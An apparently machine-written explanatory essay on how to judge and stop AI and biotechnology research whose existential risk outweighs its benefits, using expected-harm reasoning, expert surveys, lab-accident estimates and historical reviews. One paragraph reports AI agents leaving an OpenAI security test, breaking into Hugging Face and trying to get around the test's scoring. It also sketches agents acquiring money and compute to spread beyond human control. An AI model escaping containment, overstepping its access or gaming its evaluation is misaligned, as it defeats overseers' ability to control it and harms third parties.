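# How to stop AI and biotechnology research that is not worth its existential risk

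## What it means for research to carry an existential risk

In 1942, physicists working towards the first atomic bomb asked whether a nuclear explosion could ignite the atmosphere and kill everyone on Earth. They concluded from their calculations that it almost certainly could not, and continued the work. The public did not know the question had been raised, though they too would have died if the physicists had been wrong.

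Some research in artificial intelligence (AI) and biotechnology may bring large benefits but also carries a chance, perhaps a very small one, of ending humanity or permanently crippling it. Sometimes the benefits will not justify that chance. Such research is difficult to stop, partly because the people best placed to stop it are usually the people who want to do it.

Beckstead and Ord's *Managing Existential Risk from Emerging Technologies* (2014), a chapter written for the British government's chief scientific adviser, defines an existential risk as one that threatens human extinction or a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A catastrophe can therefore be existential even if some people survive. The Global Priorities Project's *Existential Risk* (2017) gives the example of a few survivors who can never rebuild society. Even a small probability of such a catastrophe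 matters, because the expected harm is the probability multiplied by the size of the harm. A 1 in 100,000 chance of killing all 8.3 billion people alive amounts to 83,000 expected deaths, not counting the generations that would never be born.

Nearly all of that cost falls on people who had no part in the decision. Economists call a cost or benefit to outsiders an externality. One remedy is a gatekeeper, a body whose permission a project needs. Under a rule of prior approval, the project must get that permission before it starts, as when a company needs a regulator's permission to try a new drug on patients. Prior approval is hardest to arrange for dispersed research, which many independent groups, funders and countries can carry out without one another's consent. Much of virology is already dispersed. Opinion is divided on whether frontier AI (models at or near the highest level of general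 capability) will become so. In a Council on Foreign Relations survey of 350 experts, 46% expected the ability to build such models to remain with a few actors in 2035, and 54% expected it to spread to dozens of states and other groups.

### Four routes from research to catastrophe

The most obvious way for research to cause an existential catastrophe is through an accident during the work. Virologists have modified H5N1 bird flu so that it spreads through the air between ferrets, and a worker who caught such a strain could carry it out of the building. In *The Precipice Revisited*, a February 2024 talk, Ord says that laboratories have a much worse record of containing pathogens than people realise. He adds that credible investigations are split about evenly on whether Covid began with a laboratory escape. Covid did not threaten humanity's survival, but an engineered virus might be worse.

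In deliberate misuse, the research goes as planned, but someone else turns its results into a weapon. Beckstead and Ord describe a single undetected terrorist group that builds and releases an engineered pathogen once the tools to do so have become cheap and common. Ord grants that very few people want to do this, but he worries that the more people are able to, the more likely it is that one of them will want to. He also worries that language models can add to that number by teaching the methods. To endanger humanity's future, according to the Global Priorities Project, a pathogen would need an extremely high death rate (or the ability to destroy fertility), extreme infectiousness, and symptoms that appear too late for anyone to respond. The project judged in 2017 that making such a pathogen was close to impossible, but that falling costs might eventually allow states, and perhaps terrorists,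 to do it.

Publishing dangerous knowledge is a separate route to harm because the harm can begin after a laboratory has finished its work safely. In 2001 Australian researchers reported that they had modified mousepox, a disease that does not normally kill mice, and accidentally raised its death rate to 60%, even in animals immune to the original virus. By 2003 a team under Mark Buller had raised the rate to 100%, though it also found treatments that protected the mice. This work caused concern because smallpox belongs to the same family of viruses. Someone would still have to misuse the knowledge or have an accident with it, but once people have read a method, the author and editor cannot take it back.

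Only AI research could lead to catastrophe through loss of control, in which a system pursues a goal by means that its developers never authorised and they cannot stop it. In a small example in July 2026, AI agents (programs that carry out tasks with little supervision) left the closed environment of a security test at OpenAI and broke into Hugging Face, another AI company. About 700 agents joined the attack, mainly to learn how the test's scoring worked and get around it, according to the investigation described in the Czech site Smartmania's *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří*. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) summarises a much larger version sketched by Dean Ball, OpenAI's head of strategic futures, in which agents earn money, buy their own computing power and spread across networks where no human controls them.

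### Why a project that is bad for the world can be good for its owner

If a firm of 1,000 people runs a project with a 1 in 10,000 chance of killing everyone, the expected number of deaths is 830,000 worldwide, but only a tenth of one among the firm's own staff. If the project succeeds, the firm keeps the profits and the researchers get the papers, patents and prizes. A selfish firm would go ahead even if it knew the odds and wished no one harm. Other people may also benefit, as with a vaccine, where most of the value goes to the people who receive it. A project with a large private gain may therefore still be good, but its owner's willingness to proceed is poor evidence that it is.

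Governments have a milder form of the same problem. The Global Priorities Project points out that a country that reduces existential risk pays the whole cost but receives only a small part of the benefit. Future generations, who would gain most, have no vote. Beckstead and Ord also see "a classic recipe for regulatory failure", because the costs of regulation fall on a few regulators and industries, while its benefits are spread thinly and are mostly invisible.

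Competition makes matters worse, because a firm that stops alone gives up its profits and removes little of the risk if a rival carries on. The International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* quotes Jacob Coxon, who resigned from the AI company Anthropic in September 2026, as writing that people there understand the stakes but "are locked in a race to get there first". Axios reports that the Trump administration makes the same argument about countries, saying that America cannot pause because China will not. In July 2026, more than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies asked the US government to help build the means of slowing development in case that becomes necessary (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). Geoffrey Irving, who has worked at both OpenAI and Google DeepMind, thinks that the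 companies exaggerate the coordination problem and could simply stop. He may be right that they are free to stop, but they have little selfish reason to.

### Noticing, judging and stopping

Any mechanism meant to prevent such projects has three tasks, and failing at one means failing altogether. Somebody has to notice the project, which is hard when the work takes place inside a private company or looks like ordinary science. Somebody has to judge whether its benefits justify its risk, with enough expertise to understand the work and enough independence to refuse. And somebody has to be able to stop it, even if its owners object or try to move it abroad.

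In 1986, engineers recognized a danger to the space shuttle *Challenger* and judged it too great, but the launch went ahead. *Big Bang, Low Bar* (Price 2023) recounts how engineers at Thiokol, which supplied seals for the booster rockets, had warned six months before the launch that the seals could fail and kill the crew. The day before the launch, with freezing weather forecast, they concluded that it was too dangerous to fly, and their managers at first agreed. NASA officials objected, the managers overruled the engineers, and seven people died. Price, a philosopher, observes that there were at least institutions responsible for making the decision, and wrote in 2023 that nobody had yet built such institutions for AI.

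*Challenger* also shows how far apart informed judgements of a risk can be. NASA's management said it aimed for a 1 in 100,000 chance of catastrophic failure. The engineers whom the physicist Richard Feynman consulted put the chance at about 1 in 100. They disagreed by a factor of a thousand about a machine that had already flown. Nobody has ever observed an existential catastrophe, so estimates of that risk will probably be less reliable.

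### How likely experts think a catastrophe is

The warnings about AI come largely from people who build it. In 2023, hundreds of prominent figures, including leading AI scientists, signed a statement that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. In September 2026, Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science (research on making AI systems act as people intend) at Anthropic, put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade at more than 10%. The Financial Express' *'AI could kill all humans'* reports that he gave this as his personal view and said the risk from present models is low. Geoffrey Hinton, a Nobel laureate and AI pioneer, called 10% "not an unreasonable estimate" but said in the same interview that nobody knows how to estimate the risk.

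In 2023 the research group AI Impacts asked AI researchers how likely AI was to cause human extinction or a "similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species". The median of 1,321 answers was 5% and the mean 16.2%, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). Smartmania reports that when AI Impacts repeated the survey in December 2024, the median was 10% and the mean 18%, although only about a tenth of the people approached replied. The middle half of the answers ranged from 1% to 25%. Hanania, in *Which Experts Should You Trust on AI Doom?*, takes that spread as a sign that the field cannot agree on anything.

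A more careful question produces lower numbers. In May and June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute asked experts for *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* how likely AI was to cause a catastrophe that kills more than 10% of humanity within a five-year period. The median expert put the chance at 0.08% by 2030 and 2% by 2100 if AI progresses slowly and remains a capable assistant, and at 1% and 10% if AI can match or surpass the best humans at mental and physical work by 2030. The same experts should think extinction less likely still, because it would require far more deaths. But the question leaves out a permanent loss of human control in which few people die.

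Estimates for engineered pandemics are scarcer. In *The Precipice* (2020), Ord estimated the existential risk over the next hundred years at 1 in 30 from pandemics, mostly engineered ones, and 1 in 10 from AI that does not share human aims. These were rounded best guesses, and in 2024 he saw no clear sign that either risk had risen or fallen.

None of these figures is a very reliable measurement of the risk. In a 2012 survey, 29 of 100 leading AI researchers replied. Beckstead and Ord pointed out that these researchers are experts in building AI systems, not necessarily in forecasting how the systems will affect society, and that their probabilities express personal confidence. Answers also depend on how the question is worded and who is asked. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) notes that researchers may be unusually hopeful about their own field.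 The audience at a Harvard event on AI risk gave a mean of 50.5% when asked nearly the same question as the researchers surveyed in 2023. The surveys do support the weaker claim that many informed people do not consider the risk negligible.

### The sceptics' case

Some critics reply that the probabilities are speculation presented as science. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute and a former safety engineer at OpenAI, told Scripps News' *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that a scientific claim has to be open to disproof, or it starts to resemble a religious one. In the same article, Eric Xing, who holds doctorates in microbiology and computer science, says an AI-made plague would be hard to produce because the parts of a virus have to come together in the right order and at the right temperature, and one misplaced piece ruins the whole.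 If this were easy, Xing adds, drug design would be easy too. This is a good reason to lower the estimate for that particular path. No forecast of extinction can fully meet Khlaaf's standard, since nobody would be left to check it, but researchers can test steps on the way, such as whether a model deceives its evaluators or breaks out of a test.

Other critics object that talk of extinction distracts from the harms AI does now. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* lists discrimination and harms to privacy and labour rights. According to TVW's *The AI Regulation Debate* (2026), Yann LeCun, formerly Meta's chief AI scientist, thinks the risk of an AI takeover is overblown and sees the biggest danger in "capture and centralized control of AI". Others suspect that large companies publicize the danger to encourage rules that would shut out smaller competitors.

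Sceptics can also point to what researchers say when they aren't asked for a probability of doom. O'Donovan, Gurakan and colleagues (2026) surveyed more than 4,000 AI researchers for *What are AI researchers worried about?* in the summer of 2024. According to Tech Brew (2025), 54% thought that AI has more benefits than risks and 9% thought the reverse. The team also asked an open question about what worried researchers most, and concluded in RAI UK's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* that extinction was not the main answer. These findings don't necessarily conflict with a belief in extinction risk, since a person can put a 5% chance on extinction, expect AI to do more good than harm, and still worry most about misinformation.

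Price replies to the sceptics that the worse a possible failure is, the less probable it has to be before anyone may ignore it, so those who would set the risk aside need much stronger evidence than those who would look into it. He also sees no reason why a government cannot attend to present and future harms together. His argument about evidence is a good reason not to dismiss the risk unexamined, but it does not show that any given project should stop. Without some limit, it would also apply to every disaster anyone can imagine. Beckstead and Ord set such a limit by confining their advice to risks with "a sufficient baseline of scientific plausibility".

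If the sceptics are even partly right, a mechanism can also fail by stopping good research. Over 150 years, British incomes rose more than sevenfold and life expectancy doubled to about 80, and Beckstead and Ord credit technology with a large part of both. People disagree about the ferret experiments for this reason. Defenders say the work helped with vaccines and with monitoring natural outbreaks. Opponents answer that it did little for vaccines, and that laboratories sequence wild flu samples too late for the results to help much with monitoring. Opponents therefore expect a ban to improve safety, while defenders expect it to weaken protection against the next pandemic.

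Price borrows a comparison from the philosopher Heather Douglas. An emergency room accepts many false alarms so as to miss very few heart attacks, whereas a criminal court lets some guilty people go so as to convict very few innocent ones. A gatekeeper for dangerous research faces the same kind of choice. There is a good case for following the emergency room, because researchers can usually reapply with better safeguards after a refusal, while extinction is irreversible. False alarms still harm people, including patients who wait longer for a treatment.

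## Weighing a project's benefit against a small chance of extinction

Under a simple test, a dangerous project should go ahead only if its expected benefit exceeds *p* × *L*, where *p* is the probability that it causes a catastrophe and *L* is the loss if it does. Both the benefit and the loss have to be counted for everyone affected, not only the project's owner.

Expressing *L* in money requires putting a dollar value on a life. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones (2023) uses about $10 million, a typical American figure. It reflects what people pay to avoid small risks, not what they would accept to give up their lives. If 100,000 people would each pay $100 to escape a 1 in 100,000 chance of death, they would pay $10 million in total to prevent one death.

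If a life is valued at $10 million, a one-in-a-million chance of killing 8 billion people amounts to 8,000 expected deaths, or a loss of $80 billion. Very few experiments could promise a benefit that large. At one in a billion, the expected loss falls to 8 deaths, or $80 million, and a moderately successful drug could provide that much benefit. Governments of poorer countries generally place a lower value on a life. Using a world average would let more projects through, but it would also count a death in a poor country for less than a death in a rich one.

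The answer changes greatly if future generations count. In *A critical look at risk assessments for global catastrophes*, the Cambridge physicist Kent (2003) supposes that 10 billion people at a time, each living 100 years, could inhabit the Earth for another billion years. That makes 10¹⁷ lives, so a one-in-a-billion chance of extinction means an expected loss of 100 million lives instead of 8. Kent calls the calculation crude. He suggests that readers test their own view by asking whether it would be far worse for everyone to die than for almost everyone to die. Anyone who answers yes is giving great weight to people who do not yet exist. Counting future lives can also increase a project's benefit, because a discovery may save or enable many of them, and Kent accepts that this could offset some of the risk.

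### When the safety argument is wrong

Any estimate of *p* has to come from scientific reasoning, which may contain a mistake. Ord, Hillerbrand and Sandberg (2008), in *Probing the Improbable*, point out that a safety report gives the probability of a catastrophe only on the assumption that the report's own argument is sound. If X is the catastrophe and A means that the argument is sound, the probability that matters is

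P(X) = P(X | A) P(A) + P(X | not A) P(not A)

where the vertical bar means "given". The safety report supplies P(X | A), and its readers have to estimate the rest.

Suppose a report estimates the chance of catastrophe at one in a billion. Its readers think there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the argument is flawed and, if it is, a 1 in 1,000 chance of catastrophe. The second half of the formula is then one in a million, which makes the total chance of catastrophe about a thousand times the report's figure. The expected cost rises from $80 million to about $80 billion, nearly all of it due to the possibility that the argument is flawed.

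A 1 in 1,000 chance of a flaw is not a harsh assumption. Ord and colleagues cite a study estimating that journals would retract between 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 100 biomedical papers if every journal received as much scrutiny as the leading ones. A mistake can lie in the theory, the model or the calculation. Lord Kelvin put the age of the Earth at 20 to 40 million years because physicists did not yet know about radioactive heating. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo bomb understood the theory but left one reaction out of their model, so the explosion was 15 megatons instead of the 4 to 8 they had predicted. NASA lost a Mars spacecraft in 1999 because one piece of software used imperial units and another metric.

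Extremely small risk estimates are less reassuring than they seem. According to *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017), the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a chance below 10⁻⁴⁰ that a particle collider would cause a black-hole disaster. When an estimate is that small, almost all the remaining risk comes from the possibility that the argument behind it is wrong.

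A mistake can make an estimate too high as well as too low, but correcting an estimate that is already close to zero can lower it by almost nothing. P(X | not A) is harder to deal with, because estimating it is close to guesswork. Most mistakes in a safety argument are harmless, since a wrong sign in a proof that a machine is safe does not make the machine dangerous. Retraction rates indicate how often arguments fail but provide very little information about what happens when they do.

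Still, somebody has to justify a low probability of disaster in the case where the safety argument is flawed. For the Large Hadron Collider, Ord and colleagues supposed that society would accept 1,000 expected deaths and that the safety argument had only a 1 in 10,000 chance of being flawed. The chance of disaster given a flaw would then have to be below 0.15%, and they knew of no argument that it was that low. They recommend having other people repeat the calculations, appointing a "red team" to argue that the danger is real, and adding independent safety arguments so that one can hold if another fails.

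This correction hardly matters for AI. If the starting estimate is 10%, an error term might raise it to 10.001%. The problem is that starting estimates vary so much, both for AI and for some research in biology.

### Two estimates for the same kind of laboratory

Influenza researchers have records of real accidents, yet their estimates of the risk differ by a factor of millions. *Moratorium on Research Intended To Create Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens* (Lipsitch and Inglesby, 2014) calculates the risk of making virulent flu strains that spread easily between mammals. It starts from four staff infections over 2,044 laboratory-years at American biosafety level 3 laboratories (the second-highest level of containment), a rate of about 0.2% per laboratory per year. In models, such an infection has a 5% to 60% chance of spreading widely. Multiplying these figures gives a 0.01% to 0.1% chance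 of starting a pandemic for each year that one laboratory does the work.

Lipsitch and Inglesby estimated 2,000 to 1.4 million expected deaths per laboratory-year. They assumed that a pandemic would infect 24% to 38% of the world's population, as past flu pandemics did, and kill between 1% and 60% of those infected. The upper figure is close to the recorded death rate for people with H5N1 bird flu. (They give 2 million as the pandemic's lowest death toll, but their inputs yield about 17 million, which is the number consistent with 2,000 expected deaths.) Accident data from a US government institute gave 10,000 to more than 10 million expected deaths per full-time worker-year. At $10 million a life, even 2,000 deaths cost $20 billion, so a laboratory would have to produce benefits of that size every year to justify the risk.

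In *Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets* (2015), Ron Fouchier replied in defense of work like his own at Erasmus MC in Rotterdam. None of the four infections had involved a virus, so he put the starting risk of infection below 1 in 70,000 per worker-year. He divided this by 10 for sealed cabinets, training and working in pairs, by about 3 for vaccination, and by 5 for antiviral drugs after an exposure. He then divided the chance of onward spread by 100 because a vaccinated and treated worker would shed less virus, by another 100 for quarantine, and by 2 because a virus adapted to ferrets would spread less well in people. He concluded that a facility with ten workers would start an outbreak less than once in 33 billion years.

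Fouchier knew his laboratory's safeguards, and Lipsitch and Inglesby had said that their figures might be too high for laboratories with extra precautions. But he admitted that nobody had measured how well the individual measures work, and he assumed the factor of 10. He also multiplied the factors as though each safeguard would fail independently, but drugs and quarantine both depend on somebody noticing the exposure. If one exposure in ten went unnoticed, his highest estimate would rise at least fiftyfold, but would still be tiny.

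In their *Reply to "Studies on Influenza Virus Transmission between Ferrets"* (2015), Lipsitch and Inglesby used the standard statistical rule that an event nobody has observed could still have a true rate as high as 3 divided by the number of observations. For 2,044 laboratory-years that is 0.15%, slightly below the 0.2% they started with. They added that staff had caught infections in high-containment laboratories in several other countries, and that laboratories usually under-report them. *Modeling the effects of routine screening for accidental lab-acquired infections* counts more than 50 documented accidental exposures to dangerous pathogens between 1975 and 2016, including three SARS outbreaks linked to laboratories. This evidence undermines Fouchier's figure as a guide to laboratories in general more than as a guide to his own.

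They also disagreed about the death rate. Fouchier thought a rate near 60% was unrealistic, because people with mild bird flu rarely get tested and because no ferret had died after catching the virus through the air. He may well be right, but the low end of Lipsitch and Inglesby's range already assumes a rate of 1%.

A decision-maker who can't settle the dispute should not simply use the lower number. Someone who is 90% sure of Fouchier's answer and gives Lipsitch and Inglesby the other 10% should still expect at least 200 deaths, or $2 billion in costs, per laboratory-year. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* cites a third estimate, by the consultancy Gryphon Scientific, which put the chance of an accidental pandemic from all such research in the United States at 0.002% to 0.1% a year. Because that estimate covers every American laboratory together, it is lower than Lipsitch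 and Inglesby's range for a single laboratory, but it is still far above Fouchier's. Small annual risks also add up. In 2017, 14 laboratories around the world worked on bird flu modified to spread through the air between mammals. At Lipsitch and Inglesby's rates, ten years of work in all of them would carry a 1.4% to 13% chance of starting a pandemic.

Lipsitch and Inglesby argue that a dangerous experiment should get credit only for what it adds beyond the next best use of the money, such as safer flu research or better vaccines. Unforeseen benefits, which defenders of basic science often say are its greatest, give no reason to prefer the dangerous experiment, because safer experiments funded with the same money would have them too.

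Disagreement about the risk affects even the case for science as a whole. *The Returns to Science in the Presence of Technological Risk* (2023) weighs science's gains in health and income against the risk of engineered pandemics. It uses forecasts from a tournament in which people with strong forecasting records put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 1% and experts put it at 6%. If the possible end of civilisation is left out, the benefits of science far outweigh the harms. If it is included, the result depends on whose forecasts one believes and how much weight one gives the distant future.

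### How much risk a very large benefit can justify

AI might bring far larger benefits than flu research could. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones asks how much risk of extinction people should accept in return for very rapid economic growth.

In his first model, using AI makes consumption per person grow at a rate *g* but carries a chance *δ* of ending humanity in each year of use. People should continue until

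v(c) = g / δ

where v(c) is the value of a year of life divided by a year's consumption. In the United States it is about 6, since a year of life is worth around $250,000 and the average person consumes about $40,000. With 10% growth and a 1% annual risk, the right-hand side is 10. People should therefore keep using the AI until they are so rich that a year of life is worth ten years of consumption.

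How soon that happens depends on how quickly the value of extra money falls as people get richer. Economists describe this with a utility function, which turns consumption into well-being. A number called γ measures how sharply the function curves. If γ is 1 (log utility), every doubling of consumption adds the same amount of well-being, without limit. If γ is 2 or more, well-being approaches an upper limit as consumption grows.

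In Jones's model, if the AI carries a 1% annual risk of extinction, people with log utility should run it for 40 years, becoming 55 times richer and accepting a 1 in 3 chance of extinction over that period. With γ = 2, they should stop after four and a half years, when they are 57% richer and have accepted a 4% chance. If the annual risk is 2%, they should not start at all under either utility function. Jones says he made up both risk figures to illustrate the model.

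In his second model, people face the risk once, when they adopt the technology, instead of every year. The table gives the largest chance of extinction worth accepting. "Infinite consumption" means a singularity, in which AI makes growth accelerate without limit. Halving the death rate means people live 200 years on average instead of 100.

| γ | 10% growth | 10% growth, death rate halved | Infinite consumption | Infinite consumption, death rate halved |
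|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 (almost log) | 35% | 57.2% | 93.4% | 95.1% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29.0% | 7.1% | 30.4% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 26.9% |

If well-being has a ceiling, infinite wealth is worth only slightly more than 10% growth. Longer lives make a much larger difference, because the gamble puts survival at stake and extra years of life do not lose value the way extra money does. Jones finds the log results unappealing, and many economists prefer values of γ above 1.

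In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, the median estimate of the risk of extinction or something similarly bad was 5%. That is almost exactly the limit for γ = 2 with rapid growth alone, well above the limit for γ = 3, and far below either limit if AI also doubles the human lifespan. People who agree about the danger could therefore reasonably reach opposite conclusions. Even 1.9%, the lowest limit in the table, means about 150 million expected deaths, so the case for accepting such a risk depends on whether the promised benefits are real.

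Concern for future generations does not always favour caution. If AI brings only wealth, the acceptable risk of extinction falls towards zero as we give more weight to future people. If AI also halves the death rate, all future people live longer too, and in one of Jones's examples a 90% chance of extinction is worth accepting. I would be reluctant to trust any policy that leads to that conclusion.

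The models also leave out the option of waiting. Jones notes that it may be better to delay AI until safety research has lowered the risk, and his limits apply only once further delay no longer helps. The models also treat a 10% chance that everyone dies as no worse than the certain death of 10% of people. Most people probably think extinction is worse, and if they are right, the limits should be lower.

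In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?* (2025), Jones estimates how much spending on AI safety would be justified. If a life is valued at $10 million, avoiding a 1% chance of death is worth $100,000 per person, which is more than a year of American output per head. Spread over twenty years, that would justify spending about 5% of GDP annually, if the money were effective enough. His fuller model supports spending at least 1% of GDP a year in most of the cases he tried, even when future generations are given no value. For comparison, Jones estimates that the United States in effect gave up about 4% of GDP during Covid to address a mortality risk of roughly 0.3%. This argument is stronger than his growth models because it doesn't depend on a guess about how rich AI will make people, although it does depend on safety spending being effective.

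### Why an infinite cost gives no answer

The test can't help anyone choose if *L* is infinite, as it is for people who feel that no finite benefit could justify any chance of extinction. *p* × *L* is then infinite for every *p* above zero, so every project with any conceivable chance of ending the world fails the test. Stopping a project fails too, since a cancelled experiment might have led to the vaccine that saved humanity.

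Richard Posner, an American judge and a leading figure in the economic analysis of law, avoided this in his book *Catastrophe* (2004) by giving extinction a finite price of $600 trillion, which he meant as a low figure. At a risk of 1 in 10 million a year, the expected loss is $60 million a year, which can be compared with the value of a collider's discoveries. Critics may dispute the price, but they can substitute their own and see whether the answer changes.

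Kent weighed the risk of a collider in New York State against its benefit without putting a price on either. One safety paper had put the chance of catastrophe below 1 in 50 million. Kent multiplied that by the 6 billion people then alive and got up to 120 expected deaths. He doubted that any government would approve an experiment certain to kill 120 people, whatever physicists might learn from it. The head of a panel at CERN, the European physics laboratory, called the multiplication "absurd", but he would have had to explain why 120 expected deaths matter less than 120 certain ones. Kent stressed that 120 is the maximum under this bound and that the true risk may be zero.

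Even if *L* is finite, its enormous size leaves the problem of invented disasters, which philosophers call Pascal's mugging. Ord and colleagues answer with the example of dropping a pencil. Nobody knows of any way this could destroy the world, so *not* dropping the pencil seems just as likely to do so, and the two possibilities cancel out. A project deserves special scrutiny when there is a plausible mechanism by which going ahead would make catastrophe more likely. For AI, Price replies that the probabilities people claim are very far from tiny.

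### People who never agreed to the risk

A project could pass the test and still wrong the people it endangers, because they didn't consent to the risk. Lipsitch and Galvani (2014), in *Ethical Alternatives to Experiments with Novel Potential Pandemic Pathogens*, appeal to the Nuremberg Code, the statement of research ethics that followed the trials of Nazi doctors. Under the Code, an experiment may endanger life only if its humanitarian benefits outweigh the risk and researchers can't get those benefits by safer means. The Code also requires the consent of the people experimented on, but an escaped virus would reach billions of people who never consented.

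In *Democratising Risk* (2021), Carla Zoe Cremer and Luke Kemp raise the related objection that the study of existential risk relies heavily on a moral outlook most people do not share, including hope for a technological utopia and great concern for the very distant future. They want a more diverse field and democratic control over the policies it recommends. They aim this criticism at scholars of risk, but it applies at least as strongly to a company or laboratory that decides alone what risks everyone else should face. Jones observes that poor people have more to gain from growth and would rationally accept larger gambles than rich people, so a decision based on a single value of γ overrides one group or the other.

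Defenders of the cost test can reply that unanimous consent is impossible. If everyone had a veto, nobody could fly a plane over a city. Refusing a project also affects people without their consent, such as patients the research would have saved. These replies rule out requiring everyone's permission, but they do not justify leaving the decision to the researchers. Kent thinks policy on catastrophic risk should follow the majority's view, after a debate that includes experts with no stake in the experiment. A majority could still accept a risk on behalf of a minority that objects, as majorities do with nuclear power.

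### Setting a limit in advance

Many industries set a risk threshold, a level of risk above which work must stop or become safer, so that they don't have to argue about every project afresh. Kent wants governments to agree on such limits before anyone proposes a particular experiment, so that scientists do not choose a standard to suit their own project.

He derives a limit from British rules on nuclear waste, which capped the risk of an event that would typically kill about five people at one in a million a year. Applying the same standard to the whole of humanity gives a limit of about 10⁻¹⁵ a year, or one in a million billion. Counting future lives lowers it to 10⁻²².

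Limits as strict as these are hard to meet because the argument that a project is safe may be flawed. If a safety case has a 1 in 1,000 chance of being wrong, the project can meet the first limit only if the chance of catastrophe is below one in a trillion even when the case is wrong. It is hard to see how anyone could show that for a project with a plausible route to disaster, so in practice the limit would ban such projects. Kent is more hopeful. He thinks that research done well in advance could lower many risk bounds by several orders of magnitude, and that society could revise the limit if it proved unworkable.

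A looser proposal, the "asteroid test", would accept an artificial extinction risk if it were smaller than the natural risk from an asteroid, which is about one in a billion a year. Fouchier makes a similar comparison when he argues that the next flu pandemic is far more likely to come from nature than from a laboratory. Kent objects that an unavoidable danger does not justify adding an avoidable one. Everyone will die of something, yet nobody would excuse an industry for killing 10,000 bystanders a year on the grounds that their deaths barely changed the total.

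Thresholds also ignore benefits. A limit of one in a million would permit a pointless experiment just below it and forbid a life-saving one just above it. It would also let risks accumulate, since a thousand projects at the limit would together carry about a 0.1% chance of extinction. A sensible rule would therefore cap the total risk as well as each project's risk, and still require each project to be worth doing.

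In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI* (2024), Leonie Koessler, Jonas Schuett and Markus Anderljung proposed that AI companies should state how much risk is too much, but should not yet rely on that limit directly, because estimates of AI risk are unreliable. Companies would instead use the limit to help set capability thresholds, which testers can check more easily. A company might decide, for instance, that a model able to guide a novice through making a biological weapon needs stronger safeguards. The researchers think regulators should eventually set the acceptable level of risk, since companies have an interest in setting it too high.

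Even a regulator with an agreed limit on risk would have trouble applying it to a particular AI model. The surveys cover the risk from all AI over years or decades, but a regulator has to decide about one model from one company. Each company could claim that its model adds almost nothing to the total risk.

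## How bomb tests and particle colliders were reviewed

A few large physics projects have received nearly the kind of review that a dangerous experiment needs. Each took years to prepare, so there was time to ask whether it could cause a disaster. Each also had a known owner, so somebody had the power to cancel it.

### Could an atomic bomb ignite the air?

In 1942, the Manhattan Project's physicists considered the danger that a bomb would heat the surrounding air enough to start nuclear reactions in it. If those reactions released heat faster than the air lost it, they would spread through the whole atmosphere. The physicists could not settle the question by experiment, because a bad result would kill everyone. They had to rely on theory and calculation. Fortunately, they understood the relevant physics fairly well, according to AI Impacts' *When scientists consider whether their research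 will end the world*.

Accounts differ on what they found. In 1959 the novelist Pearl Buck described a conversation with Arthur Compton, who had led the project's Metallurgical Laboratory. She wrote that Compton would have abandoned the bomb if the calculated chance of destroying the Earth had been above about three in a million, and that the figure was slightly lower. In 1976 Hans Bethe, who had led the project's Theoretical Division, denied that there had ever been such a probability and said that ignition was "simply impossible".

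AI Impacts thinks Compton probably did set this limit, because he lived for three years after Buck's article appeared and never disputed it. That is fairly weak evidence, since people leave many errors about themselves uncorrected. But Bethe's denial does not rule out the limit, because Compton could have said how much risk he would tolerate even if the calculation never produced any odds. Buck's claim that the calculation gave a probability just under the limit is doubtful. Comparing the heat gained with the heat lost shows whether the air can burn, but does not give a probability. To get one, the physicists would also have had to judge how likely they were to be mistaken.

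With 2.3 billion people alive in 1945, a three-in-a-million risk amounted to about 7,000 expected deaths. Compton believed a great deal was at stake, but he told Buck it would be better to accept Nazi slavery than to risk "drawing the final curtain on mankind". Germany had already surrendered by the first test, in July 1945, so defeating the Nazis could no longer count as a benefit of going ahead.

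A fairly small group of scientists and officials probably made the decision. One of the scientists complained that the danger had "somehow got into a document that went to Washington", where officials occasionally noticed it and sent the question back to the scientists. Those officials did what reviewers should do, but they learned of the danger by accident. The physicists turned out to be right, but if they had been wrong, wartime secrecy would have kept almost everyone who could have corrected them from seeing the argument.

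### Kennedy's rule of prior approval

In April 1963 President John F. Kennedy gave the US government a formal procedure for decisions of this kind. The White House's *Large-Scale Scientific or Technological Experiments with Possible Adverse Environmental Effects* (1963), also known as National Security Action Memorandum 235, applied to large experiments that might have "significant or protracted effects on the physical or biological environment". Kennedy sent it to the departments responsible for defense, agriculture and health, among others, and to the heads of the Atomic Energy Commission, NASA and the National Science Foundation. It set out the following steps:

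1. The head of the agency tells the President's science adviser about the experiment early enough for the government to change, postpone or cancel it.
2. The agency gives the adviser a detailed evaluation of the experiment's importance and of its possible direct and indirect effects.
3. The adviser checks that the agency has properly weighed the need for the experiment against the possible harm. If there is too little information, the adviser can ask the agency for more studies or carry out an independent one.
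4. The adviser recommends what to do, and an experiment that may have significant or protracted adverse effects cannot go ahead unless the President approves it.

This is a very pure form of prior approval. The head of government makes the decision and can give orders to every agency on the list. The adviser works outside the agency that wants the experiment and does not have to accept that agency's evaluation on trust.

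The procedure still relies on agencies to report their own experiments. Kennedy partly dealt with this by requiring review of any experiment that could lead to *allegations* of environmental harm, even if the agency was confident that the allegations would be false. This rule is sensible because the people running an experiment are likely to be the most confident that it is safe.

Other parts of the memorandum are weaker. It gives no figure for an acceptable risk, and the adviser only has to ensure that need and harm are "properly weighed". If an experiment has major implications for national security, as a nuclear test in the atmosphere does, the national security adviser decides case by case how to review it. Some of the most dangerous experiments could therefore get a lighter review than civilian ones. The public learns about an experiment only after the President has approved it, and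 only as far as security allows. If the harm might reach other countries, the government can consult international scientific bodies, but it keeps the final decision.

### Plutonium in space

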